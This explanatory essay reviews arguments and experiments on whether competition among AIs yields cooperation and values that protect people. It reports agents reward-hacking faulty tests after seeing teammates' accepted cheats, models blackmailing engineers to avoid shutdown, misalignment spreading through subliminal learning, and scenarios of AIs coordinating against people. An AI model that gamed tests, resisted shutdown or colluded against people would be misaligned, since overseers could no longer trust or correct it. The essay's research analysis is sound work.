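Human societies often protect people who can't protect themselves by having others punish those who harm them. A thief who robs a child has to worry about the police. AIs could do something similar. Suppose an AI can gain 2 extra points a round by robbing people, but each AI partner that finds out stops dealing with it, and the AI then loses 2 points a round starting the next round. One such partner is not enough to deter it, because the gains start sooner than the losses. With two, the AI does at least as well by not robbing if the chance of another round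 is at least one-half.

But the partners also give up profitable deals when they break off relations, so they would need a reason to do it, such as caring about people or expecting other AIs to punish them if they kept trading with the robber. People would then be safe only because powerful AIs had adopted a rule that protected them.

### Friendship and useful habits

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motives, raised a different objection in the discussion of *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. He argued that even if AIs cooperate, they may not value cooperation. A person can care about a friend for the friend's own sake, or be friendly only because it is useful. Beren's argument about limited computing power seems to treat a useful habit as a value.

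Byrnes thinks the two behave very differently when circumstances change. As a child, he learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and he dropped the habit almost at once when he grew older and it stopped serving him well. He also kept one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when someone suggested a better one. People revise such habits all the time, so an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to stop cooperating when cooperation stopped being useful to it.

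Byrnes has little preference between an AI that cooperates out of calculation and one that cooperates out of habit, because neither is a real friend. The first would betray its allies as soon as it had the opportunity, and the second might take a little longer to notice it. He adds that a sufficiently strategic AI wouldn't need inborn curiosity, playfulness or anger either, because it could work out when to explore or punish. He doubts that this is harder than working out quantum mechanics.

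Another commenter thought Beren had the order backwards. Beren argued that competition leads to cooperation and cooperation leads to friendship, but the commenter replied that in people the feeling of friendship comes first and makes them cooperate. Both can be true on different timescales. Over many generations, selection favoured animals with friendly feelings because those feelings led to useful cooperation, so within one life the feelings come first. But selection worked through feelings in animals that couldn't calculate the long-term benefits of an alliance, and AIs that can calculate them might never need the feelings.

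Real loyalty could still give AIs an advantage if they could inspect one another's motives. Suppose the chance of another round is only 30%. Two calculating players will cheat and get 1 point each, while two players who could not bear to betray each other will get 3 each. AIs known to care about their partners could therefore make deals that calculating AIs could not. This is a reason to think Byrnes's objection isn't decisive. But an AI might get the same advantage by altering itself so that it had to keep a particular promise. And if loyalty spreads because it attracts useful partners, it needn't extend to anyone else.

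Byrnes also compared the talk's reasoning to what Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a mistake in a proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber expected that an AI rewarded for compressing its observations, by finding simpler descriptions of them, would do science and create art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could earn much more by arranging for something to encrypt endless strings of zeros, which would look random, and then reveal the key. Science does earn the reward, but an AI that searched hard enough would find a way to earn more.

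Byrnes thinks people make the same mistake when they assume that friendship is the best way to win. Friendship may have been the best option for apes that couldn't copy themselves. But an AI that gets more chips can run more copies of itself and use them to acquire more resources, without needing friends.

### More than one solution

Other readers doubted that AIs would converge on human drives even if they needed drives of some kind. One argued that evolution could have found several ways to get intelligent animals to reproduce, and that other tool-using omnivores might have had social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

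Another commenter replied that affection is a matter of degree. In its simplest form, it could mean only that an animal associates a companion with food. In its richest form, it includes enjoying a friend's company, grooming them, responding to their signals and trying to help them within the customs of a particular culture. The simple form probably has a good chance of appearing in any society whose members benefit from one another, but the rich form depends on many more details of a species and its history.

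Loose definitions of values make it easy to overstate what convergence would achieve. A looser definition of "affection" makes AIs more likely to have it, but gives people less reason to care whether they do. An AI that returns to suppliers who delivered on time would meet the loosest definition.

The same difficulty applies to play and curiosity. One commenter proposed asking whether an AI would need a recognisable version of each drive to spread through the environments likely to exist soon, and thought the answer was pretty much no in every case. The commenter also worried that human decency would be a weakness, because people often cooperate when they could gain by cheating. That works while everyone involved is human, but selfish AIs that copy themselves quickly could exploit it. The commenter thought interesting cooperation might well develop among AIs, but only after people were dead.

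### Cooperation that leaves people out

One reader who liked much of the talk still suspected that it was misleading to call the AIs' values "human values". People who fear losing human values are not mainly worried that nobody will keep a contract. Companies already have reputations and make agreements, but a world containing only companies would be lifeless. The reader could easily imagine machines with trust, coalitions and something like play, but saw no good reason to be confident that people would be part of that world, or that the machines would be able to enjoy it.

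Cooperation among AIs could even make things worse for people. Another commenter compared people in such a world to a wild animal that wanders into a town. The residents may have quarrelled for years, but to the animal they act almost as a single organism. Similarly, AIs with very different goals might coordinate so well that people would, in effect, face one opponent. The hope that people could survive by playing rival AIs against each other depends on the AIs cooperating less well than Beren expects.

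Byrnes made the general point using Carlsmith's term "deep atheism", which *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes as a fundamental mistrust of Nature. Byrnes takes it to mean that no natural force systematically produces goodness. He agreed with Beren that values tend to drift when competition relaxes, but denied that competition was any more reliable.

Beren replied that he mostly agreed. He thought that competition can produce goodness, not that it always does, and that in human evolution it produced some things people call good. He still suspected that many starting points lead to cooperation, but he accepted that this cooperation needn't involve people or come with the values people think of as good.

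This concession makes the claim much weaker. Competition produced good values once, but that gives little reason to expect competition among AIs to do so again, and even less reason to expect that people will benefit if it does.

The starting population of AIs may therefore matter more than any general tendency of competition. A rule against dealing with anyone who robs people could sustain itself once most AIs followed it and punished those who didn't, but so could a rule that protected only AIs. If protecting people put AIs at only a very slight disadvantage, selection would take a long time to replace the first rule with the second. In line with this, Beren advises developers to align as many AIs as possible, so that those AIs can band together against the ones that turn out badly.

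## What do experiments with groups of AI agents show?

Beren's advice to align as many AIs as possible assumes that aligned AIs will keep behaving well among AIs that don't. Researchers have begun to test this by putting many AI agents together and recording what they do. Most of these agents are copies of a few language models.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which is when an AI passes an automatic check without doing the task properly. About 20,000 agents received programming tasks in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't do the task as specified.

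Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, where an automatic system marked code that passed the tests as accepted. The table shows how the record changed the behaviour of one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes | 33% |
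| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat the word "accepted" as permission. The sentence about acceptance was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, although none had seen a cheat. But agents can also learn a method from the record, since every honest solution had failed and the cheat was code that passed. That would explain why a third of agents cheated even after a reviewer had rejected the example.

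Neither explanation requires any change in what the agents value. Their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stayed fixed throughout. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

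Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 30% of agents were cheating within a few rounds. Cheating occurred in 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

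The networks give some support to Beren's hope that aligned AIs could band together against bad ones. Where honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating at the end. In a smaller test, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Honest agents had the most influence before cheating was rewarded. If the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% if the record carried no label.

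Some models are much better than others at resisting the influence of cheating. All five OpenAI models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Anthropic's models don't always resist, though. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

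### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups of agents also settle questions that have no right answer. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents met in random pairs and each named a letter, earning points if the letters matched. The agents remembered only their last five meetings and weren't told that they belonged to a group. Groups of 24 choosing among ten letters still all settled on one, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

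Groups choosing between Q and M settled on M more often, even though agents playing for the first time had no clear preference. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match its partner with M and then with Q next chose M 85% of the time. One that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Asking single agents for their first choice would not have revealed this bias. Interaction can also strengthen or override biases that agents already have, according to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025).

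This is a small case of value drift, although very little depends on a letter. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used opinions that people argue about, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. They told each agent in a group of 50 how many others held each opinion and asked which one it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

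P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The majority m runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, so the group tends to move toward it. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only about 3.5% of the time, and the group keeps the second. With a stronger leaning, where h is 0.5, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 88% of the time, and even a group that starts almost unanimous for the second opinion will switch to the first.

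With Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, meaning that the group holds an opinion its members wouldn't otherwise favour, though that opinion isn't necessarily the worse one. They also found that temporary pressure can change a group's opinion permanently. In one case, they added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they removed those agents. In the letter game, the share of agents with fixed choices needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

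Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that harmful ideas spread less well among AI agents than harmless ones. Newer models mostly resisted the harmful ideas, and a short warning made agents almost immune.

Outside the laboratory, agents have had their own social network, Moltbook. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 of its agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted their communities' norms and enforced them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the same statistical patterns as in human online communities, but also mentions an ongoing debate about human presence on the platform. This seriously weakens the evidence, because some of the human-like behaviour may have come from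 humans.

### Cooperation over generations

Cooperation often requires a sacrifice, unlike agreeing on a letter. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether cooperation could grow over generations of agents, using models that are now old. In each round, one agent could give up some of its resources, and its partner received twice that amount. No two agents met again, so an agent could benefit from being generous only through its reputation, which is one of Beren's six conditions for cooperation. The richer half of the 12 agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

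Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those on GPT-4o became less so, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. But the Claude agents became more generous in only three of their five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits the earlier calculation in which cooperation spreads only if enough agents cooperate at the start.

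Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested newer models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. Groups of 12 agents then played with these strategies, and successful types replaced the others until only one type was left. When the three types started in equal numbers, the aggressive type won 2% to 27% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

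Cooperation did much worse when aggressive agents started with a two-thirds majority and a tenth of moves went wrong at random. Aggression then won between 52% and 77% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Cooperation therefore has a clear advantage among agents that act reliably, but it loses much of that advantage when agents often make mistakes.

Group size also affects cooperation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), large groups whose members copied the highest earners became mostly selfish in all three games, while groups of four kept some cooperation in two of them. This is probably because a selfish member always earns more than the generous members of its own group, so copying top earners spreads selfishness. Small groups weaken this effect because some happen to contain only cooperators, and those groups earn more than selfish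 ones.

The choice of model can matter even more than the rules of the game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. Rates also changed sharply between model generations, falling from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8% to 57% among Google's. These changes happened because companies trained their models differently, which looks more like the breeding Boudry and Friederich describe than like blind selection.

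The last round of a ten-round game comes close to testing Byrnes's distinction between a real friend and a useful habit, because nobody can punish cheating afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round, but in none in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that it may just not tend to reason backwards from the end of the game.

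### Selection by markets and tests

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, came closer to letting a market determine which agents survive. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt.

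One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market did not fine mistakes but charged one unit for every token of output, so an agent lost money if it wrote more than 100 tokens. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The prompts in this market came to include lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

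Accuracy collapsed even though nobody rewarded wrong answers, because it depended on working through the problem, which cost money. The agents didn't know the rules and received no feedback, so they can't have decided to do worse work. This is Bostrom's worry on a tiny scale. The second market was extreme, since real customers would pay less for wrong answers, at least when they could check them. But they might pay nothing extra for an AI that is kind to strangers, and in that respect a real market could resemble the second one.

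In a third set of runs, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random. This isolates the second term of the Price equation, the change between an individual and its successors. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but with only ten runs, the rise could be due to chance. If it was real, rewording the prompts tended to make agents more accurate, and selection in the token market was strong enough to reverse that effect.

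Companies also select models by testing them, and an AI can pass a test for the wrong reasons. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explored this with a mathematical simulation that contains no language models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value. Models with better scores leave more descendants. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. In the simplest version, scores and values follow bell curves with correlation ρ, and the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

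¼ − arcsin(ρ)/2π

If test scores are unrelated to beliefs' true value, 25% of all beliefs score well but are harmful. At a correlation of 0.8, this falls to about 10%. Since half of all beliefs score well, about one in five of those is still harmful.

Selection then spreads some beliefs until every model holds them, which biologists call fixation. At a correlation of 0.8, the deceptive beliefs that become fixed still vary from run to run, because chance affects which beliefs spread. Selecting more strongly for high scores mainly speeds up fixation and has little effect on how many deceptive beliefs remain.

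The outcome is worse if some harmful beliefs score as well as good ones. Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters: one beneficial, one roughly neutral with low scores, and one harmful with high scores. When the harmful cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive.

One remedy, better detection of harmful beliefs, reduced deception but also lowered test scores, which a company might not accept. Another, rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs, slightly lowered true value when used alone. Combining both remedies with random new beliefs cut the deceptive share by about nine percentage points, raised true value and left test scores almost unchanged. But Eicher assumed that beliefs act independently and chose the correlations by hand, so we can't use the simulation to determine how many harmful values get past real tests.

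All these experiments are also too short to measure weak selection. Suppose again that givers leave 99 successors for every 100 that misers leave. A population that started with equal numbers of each would be 47.5% givers after ten generations, a change of less than one agent in a group of 12. Experiments this short can detect a pressure as strong as the charge for tokens, but weaker pressures could still determine the long-run outcome.

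The number of agents makes the evidence look broader than it is. About 16,000 of Vaid's agents ran on one model, so their behavior does not provide fully independent observations. Relying on one model may be realistic if a future economy also runs on copies of a few models, but it leaves very little variation for selection to act on.

None of the agents had to earn its own survival. Even in the simulated markets, researchers paid for the computing power, and bankruptcy changed an agent's prompts but not its underlying model. An AI that had to pay for its own chips and could retrain itself would face stronger pressure and have more ways to respond to it.

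### Do trained values hold in new situations?

The values that developers train into a model can last only if they carry over to situations the developers didn't foresee. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this with fictional dilemmas in which AI models had sometimes seriously misbehaved, such as by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training older Claude models on similar dilemmas improved their scores on the test, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why.

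This is encouraging for Beren's idea that a model can learn moral concepts from text and then act on them, because the training carried over even though giving advice is quite different from being tempted.

The failure of the most direct training, though, means that a model can do well on a test without having values that hold elsewhere. A multipolar future would also be a harder test than the dilemmas Kutasov and colleagues used. Its AIs might keep learning for years and pick up traits from one another through training data, so even values that carried over well at first could later change.

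## What changes when minds can be copied, merged and built from parts?

An owner can copy an AI model, add a part taken from another model, or average two models to make a third. Beren thinks this could undermine much of economics and game theory, because both fields assume that agents are indivisible. The arguments about selection and cooperation also mostly treat each AI as a separate individual with its own goals.

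### Minds made of modules

In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Beren expected most specialised AIs to be customised versions of large base models. The base model would supply common sense, and small modules would adapt it to particular jobs. He gave CivitAI as an example, a website where people download modules for an image generator and mix several to get the effect they want.

Many of these modules use a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

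W = W₀ + sBA

Here, s sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In a module of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000, which is less than 1% of the number in W₀. Multiplying B by A produces a matrix the same size as W₀, so the module can change every number in W₀, but each row of changes must be a combination of the 16 rows of A.

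Corrections for the same matrix have the same shape, so an owner can add several together, change their strengths, or subtract one to remove its effect. Beren based his comparison with bacteria on this. A bacterium can acquire drug resistance from a neighbour, and an AI could similarly acquire a skill from a rival. He noted that modules might make AIs easier to control, but would also help populations of AIs evolve.

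Being able to copy skills separately from values could help good values survive. Suppose one in a thousand AIs devotes no resources to people, and a skill that speeds up growth by 10% first appears in this group. If AIs can only copy themselves whole, selfishness spreads along with the skill, and the selfish AIs make up about half the population by the time the others have doubled 100 times. If the other AIs can download the skill as a module, they can keep up without changing their values, which is what Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption requires.

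Values could become as easy to swap as skills. If an AI's concern for people were in a separate module, an owner under pressure from competitors could remove it. In Bostrom's scenario, uploads lose their human character in a similar way, by renting one better module after another.

### How well do modules combine?

Recent experiments suggest that modules combine less easily than Beren expected. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four modules to one Llama model, for maths, programming, medicine and general language tasks. At full strength, the combination cut the model's score on school maths problems from 71% to 60%, and its programming score from 63% to 45%. Halving the strength of every module restored the maths score but raised the programming score to only 56%. No module improved the maths score by itself, and the best merges only preserved what the model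 could already do.

Merging larger collections of models gives similar results. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) merged up to 12 public versions of each of four models. Of the six methods tested, only the simplest, which adds up each version's changes to the original model, reliably improved on that model, generally by less than 1%.

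*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) tested 958 user-made modules for one model on 62 tasks. Merging them helped, but hardly more than training one new module on 100 examples of the task. Combining that new module with modules filled with random numbers worked about as well as combining it with user-made ones. Merging did have real benefits when the collection included modules made for closely related tasks.

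Merging can also have effects that neither part has alone. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) attributes one such effect to conflicts in a model's final layers. This matters for safety because testing each module separately wouldn't show how the combination behaves. A system can avoid the problem by keeping its modules apart and choosing one for each job, but *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) points out that such a system never becomes a single combined model.

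Modules also depend heavily on the base model they were made for. A module may fail even on the next version of that model, whereas some bacteria can use genes from distant species. Aharon and colleagues checked a random sample of 80 public modules and found that only 7.5% both matched their stated base model and changed it noticeably. In one test, applying a Llama 3 module to Llama 3.1 more than doubled the damage from merging.

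Most inheritance among AIs therefore still happens within families of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Models from the same family resembled one another, and siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If the changes were random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would move away from the parent in its own direction. Developers seem to push many descendants of a model in the same direction, which supports Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding.

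*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole models and their lineages as the units on which selection acts. That seems right as long as modules work poorly when moved from one model to another. If that changes, selection could also act on the modules themselves, and a module could spread because it was popular or hard to remove, even if it made the AIs that used it worse.

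### Traits that pass through unrelated data

AIs can also acquire traits from one another without anyone intending it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that broke a strict format, then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, although the numbers never mentioned them. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, whereas students of a teacher with no favourite named it 12% of the time.

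Misalignment can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found that students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Students also became misaligned when trained on correct, harmless-looking reasoning about maths problems.

The mathematics helps explain why the subject of the data matters so little. Suppose teacher and student began with the same weights, and training then changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is proportional to

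Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether the data is about owls or numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general theorem of this kind, which requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. In their experiments, the effect appeared reliably only between models with the same or closely related origins.

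Later studies disagree about how strict that limit is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student in only a few percent.

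Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models under many training settings and counted a run as a success when the student's preference exceeded that of every comparable control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. Between two different architectures, 14% succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points. A shared origin isn't strictly necessary for a preference to transfer, but it makes transfer much more likely and the gain much larger.

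The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA module. Tang and colleagues did get it with full training, so it isn't only a side effect of LoRA. But Nief and colleagues also showed that it depends on context. A student model trained to like wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when its standing instructions matched those in training, and in 13% without those instructions.

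That fragility is only partly reassuring, because a test can easily miss a trait that appears only in some contexts. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait can miss the transfer.

If most AIs descend from a few base models, those in each family may share both good and bad traits. The theorem applies to both, so well-aligned teachers could help keep related models aligned. But an error in one widely used teacher could affect a large part of the AI population at once.

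### Groups whose members sacrifice themselves

Copying could also produce groups far more united than any human organisation. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related copies of uploaded minds whose members willingly die for the group's aims.

The advantage comes from being able to delete workers. A company could save an upload when it is most rested and focused, make a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over. A group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the one that learned most, and delete the rest. Uploads that cared about their survival would try to escape. When wages are close to subsistence, even a modest productivity gain would let a lineage of uploads willing to be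 deleted outbid the others for computing power.

Some people might agree to be deleted if copies of them remain. If psychological continuity is what matters in survival, deleting a copy made last night may be no worse than forgetting a day. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the traveller dies. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death, knowing that copies will continue their work. An employer would need only a few such people, because it could copy them.

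Deletion also prevents value drift. A group could test one saved mind thoroughly, run many copies of it, and replace each copy with a fresh one before experience changed its loyalties. It could staff an entire army or police force this way. Shulman imagines a war in which a first strike destroys the enemy but also kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and replace its members once it had built new hardware.

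Today's AIs already fit part of this description. Companies start many copies from the same weights and end each one when its task is finished, without having to persuade any of them. But copies with identical weights can behave differently. In Vaid's experiments, copies of one model cheated or stayed honest depending on what they had seen. Resetting a copy also erases what it has learned. A group that wants to keep learning has to save new versions, and each version may have drifted a little from the last.

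Shulman thought superorganisms would make it easier to form a singleton, including one with objectionable values, but also easier to stop unlimited competition. For instance, two rival groups could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory and reset the inspectors regularly, so that neither side learned secrets it could use in an attack. He advised people to select and test early uploads for benevolence, because their values might be copied billions of times.

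### Merging goals

Once minds can copy themselves, counting individuals is no longer a fair way to share power. If every mind had a vote, a party could win an election by running ten billion copies of one supporter for a day. AIs that want to join forces would need another way to decide how much each one's goals count.

Beren doubted that a mind devoted to paperclips could recruit an AI that didn't care about them. Byrnes replied that the paperclip mind could offer a compromise. If the other AI wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power, the merged mind could care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both might be better off. Suppose they have 100 tonnes of metal and a fight would destroy ten. With a 1% chance of winning, the staple AI can expect 0.9 tonnes from fighting, but it gets 1 tonne from a merger that divides the metal 99 to 1. The paperclip mind gets 99 tonnes from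 the merger instead of an expected 89.1 from fighting.

However, a 1% weight doesn't guarantee 1% of the metal. A mind that maximised 0.99 × paperclips + 0.01 × staples would make no staples, because every tonne would add more to its score as paperclips. To get the 99-to-1 split, the partners must fix the shares directly or make each additional paperclip and staple count for less than the one before. People's basic needs follow that pattern, since a first meal matters far more than a thousandth. So a small weight on human welfare might keep people alive and comfortable, but it might bring them nothing if the merged mind valued their welfare at a constant rate per tonne.

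*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes a further complication when partners disagree about facts. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot divides the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet, although one of them will get no cake.

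Critch proved that any deal that can't be improved for one partner without costing the other must work like this bet. After each observation, the machine multiplies each partner's weight by the probability that partner gave to what happened:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability given to the observation

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 90% and 10%.

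Small differences in forecasting skill can therefore become large differences in influence. Suppose an event happens on 60% of days. Each day, an AI gives it a 60% chance and its human partner gives it a 50% chance. The ratio of the AI's weight to the person's is multiplied by 1.2 on days when the event happens and by 0.8 on other days. If they start with equal weight, the AI will typically have about 99% of the total after 230 days. The person would have agreed to this arrangement in advance because they expected to gain influence from it.

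People could avoid this loss by adopting the AI's forecasts, since Critch's result shows that the weights stay fixed when both partners hold the same beliefs. But they would then have to trust forecasts from a partner that might gain by misleading them. They could also insist on fixed weights and give up the bets. By their own estimates, this would leave them somewhat worse off, but it would protect them from overconfidence.

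### What weight could people bargain for?

Critch's result doesn't determine how much weight each partner should have at the start. A machine that serves one partner and ignores the other also meets his condition, because helping the second would leave the first worse off. The deal each partner will accept depends on what it could get without one. If the partners can transfer resources freely, a standard solution from the mathematician John Nash gives each partner what it could get alone plus half the gain from cooperating.

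The table applies this rule to people and AIs in four hypothetical situations. Together they could produce 100 units of resources.

| Situation | AIs get alone | People get alone | Gain from merging | People's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People control the chips and power stations | 10 | 60 | 30 | 75 |
| People own a lot, but AIs can manage without them | 70 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| People own little | 95 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
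| AIs could take everything at no cost | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People would therefore get the best terms while AIs still depended on them. But an early deal would help only if AIs couldn't rewrite it once they became stronger. People would also have to put their values into a form a machine could pursue, at a time when they understood the machine least. Critch adds that each side has a reason to exaggerate how well it could do alone, so even a deal that would benefit everyone might fail.

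### Programs that read each other's code

AIs might trust one another more easily than people do, because they could inspect each other's code before making a deal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation depends on the chance of another round. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate even if they meet only once.

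The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. With the earlier payoffs, two CliqueBots get 3 points each, compared with 1 each for two cheats. Neither owner could do better by switching to a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. But Critch explains in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that this cooperation is very fragile. Adding a comment to one program would make the two cheat each other, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

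FairBot is more flexible. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate rather than waiting for each other forever, even if they are written in different programming languages. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the same argument to groups of agents.

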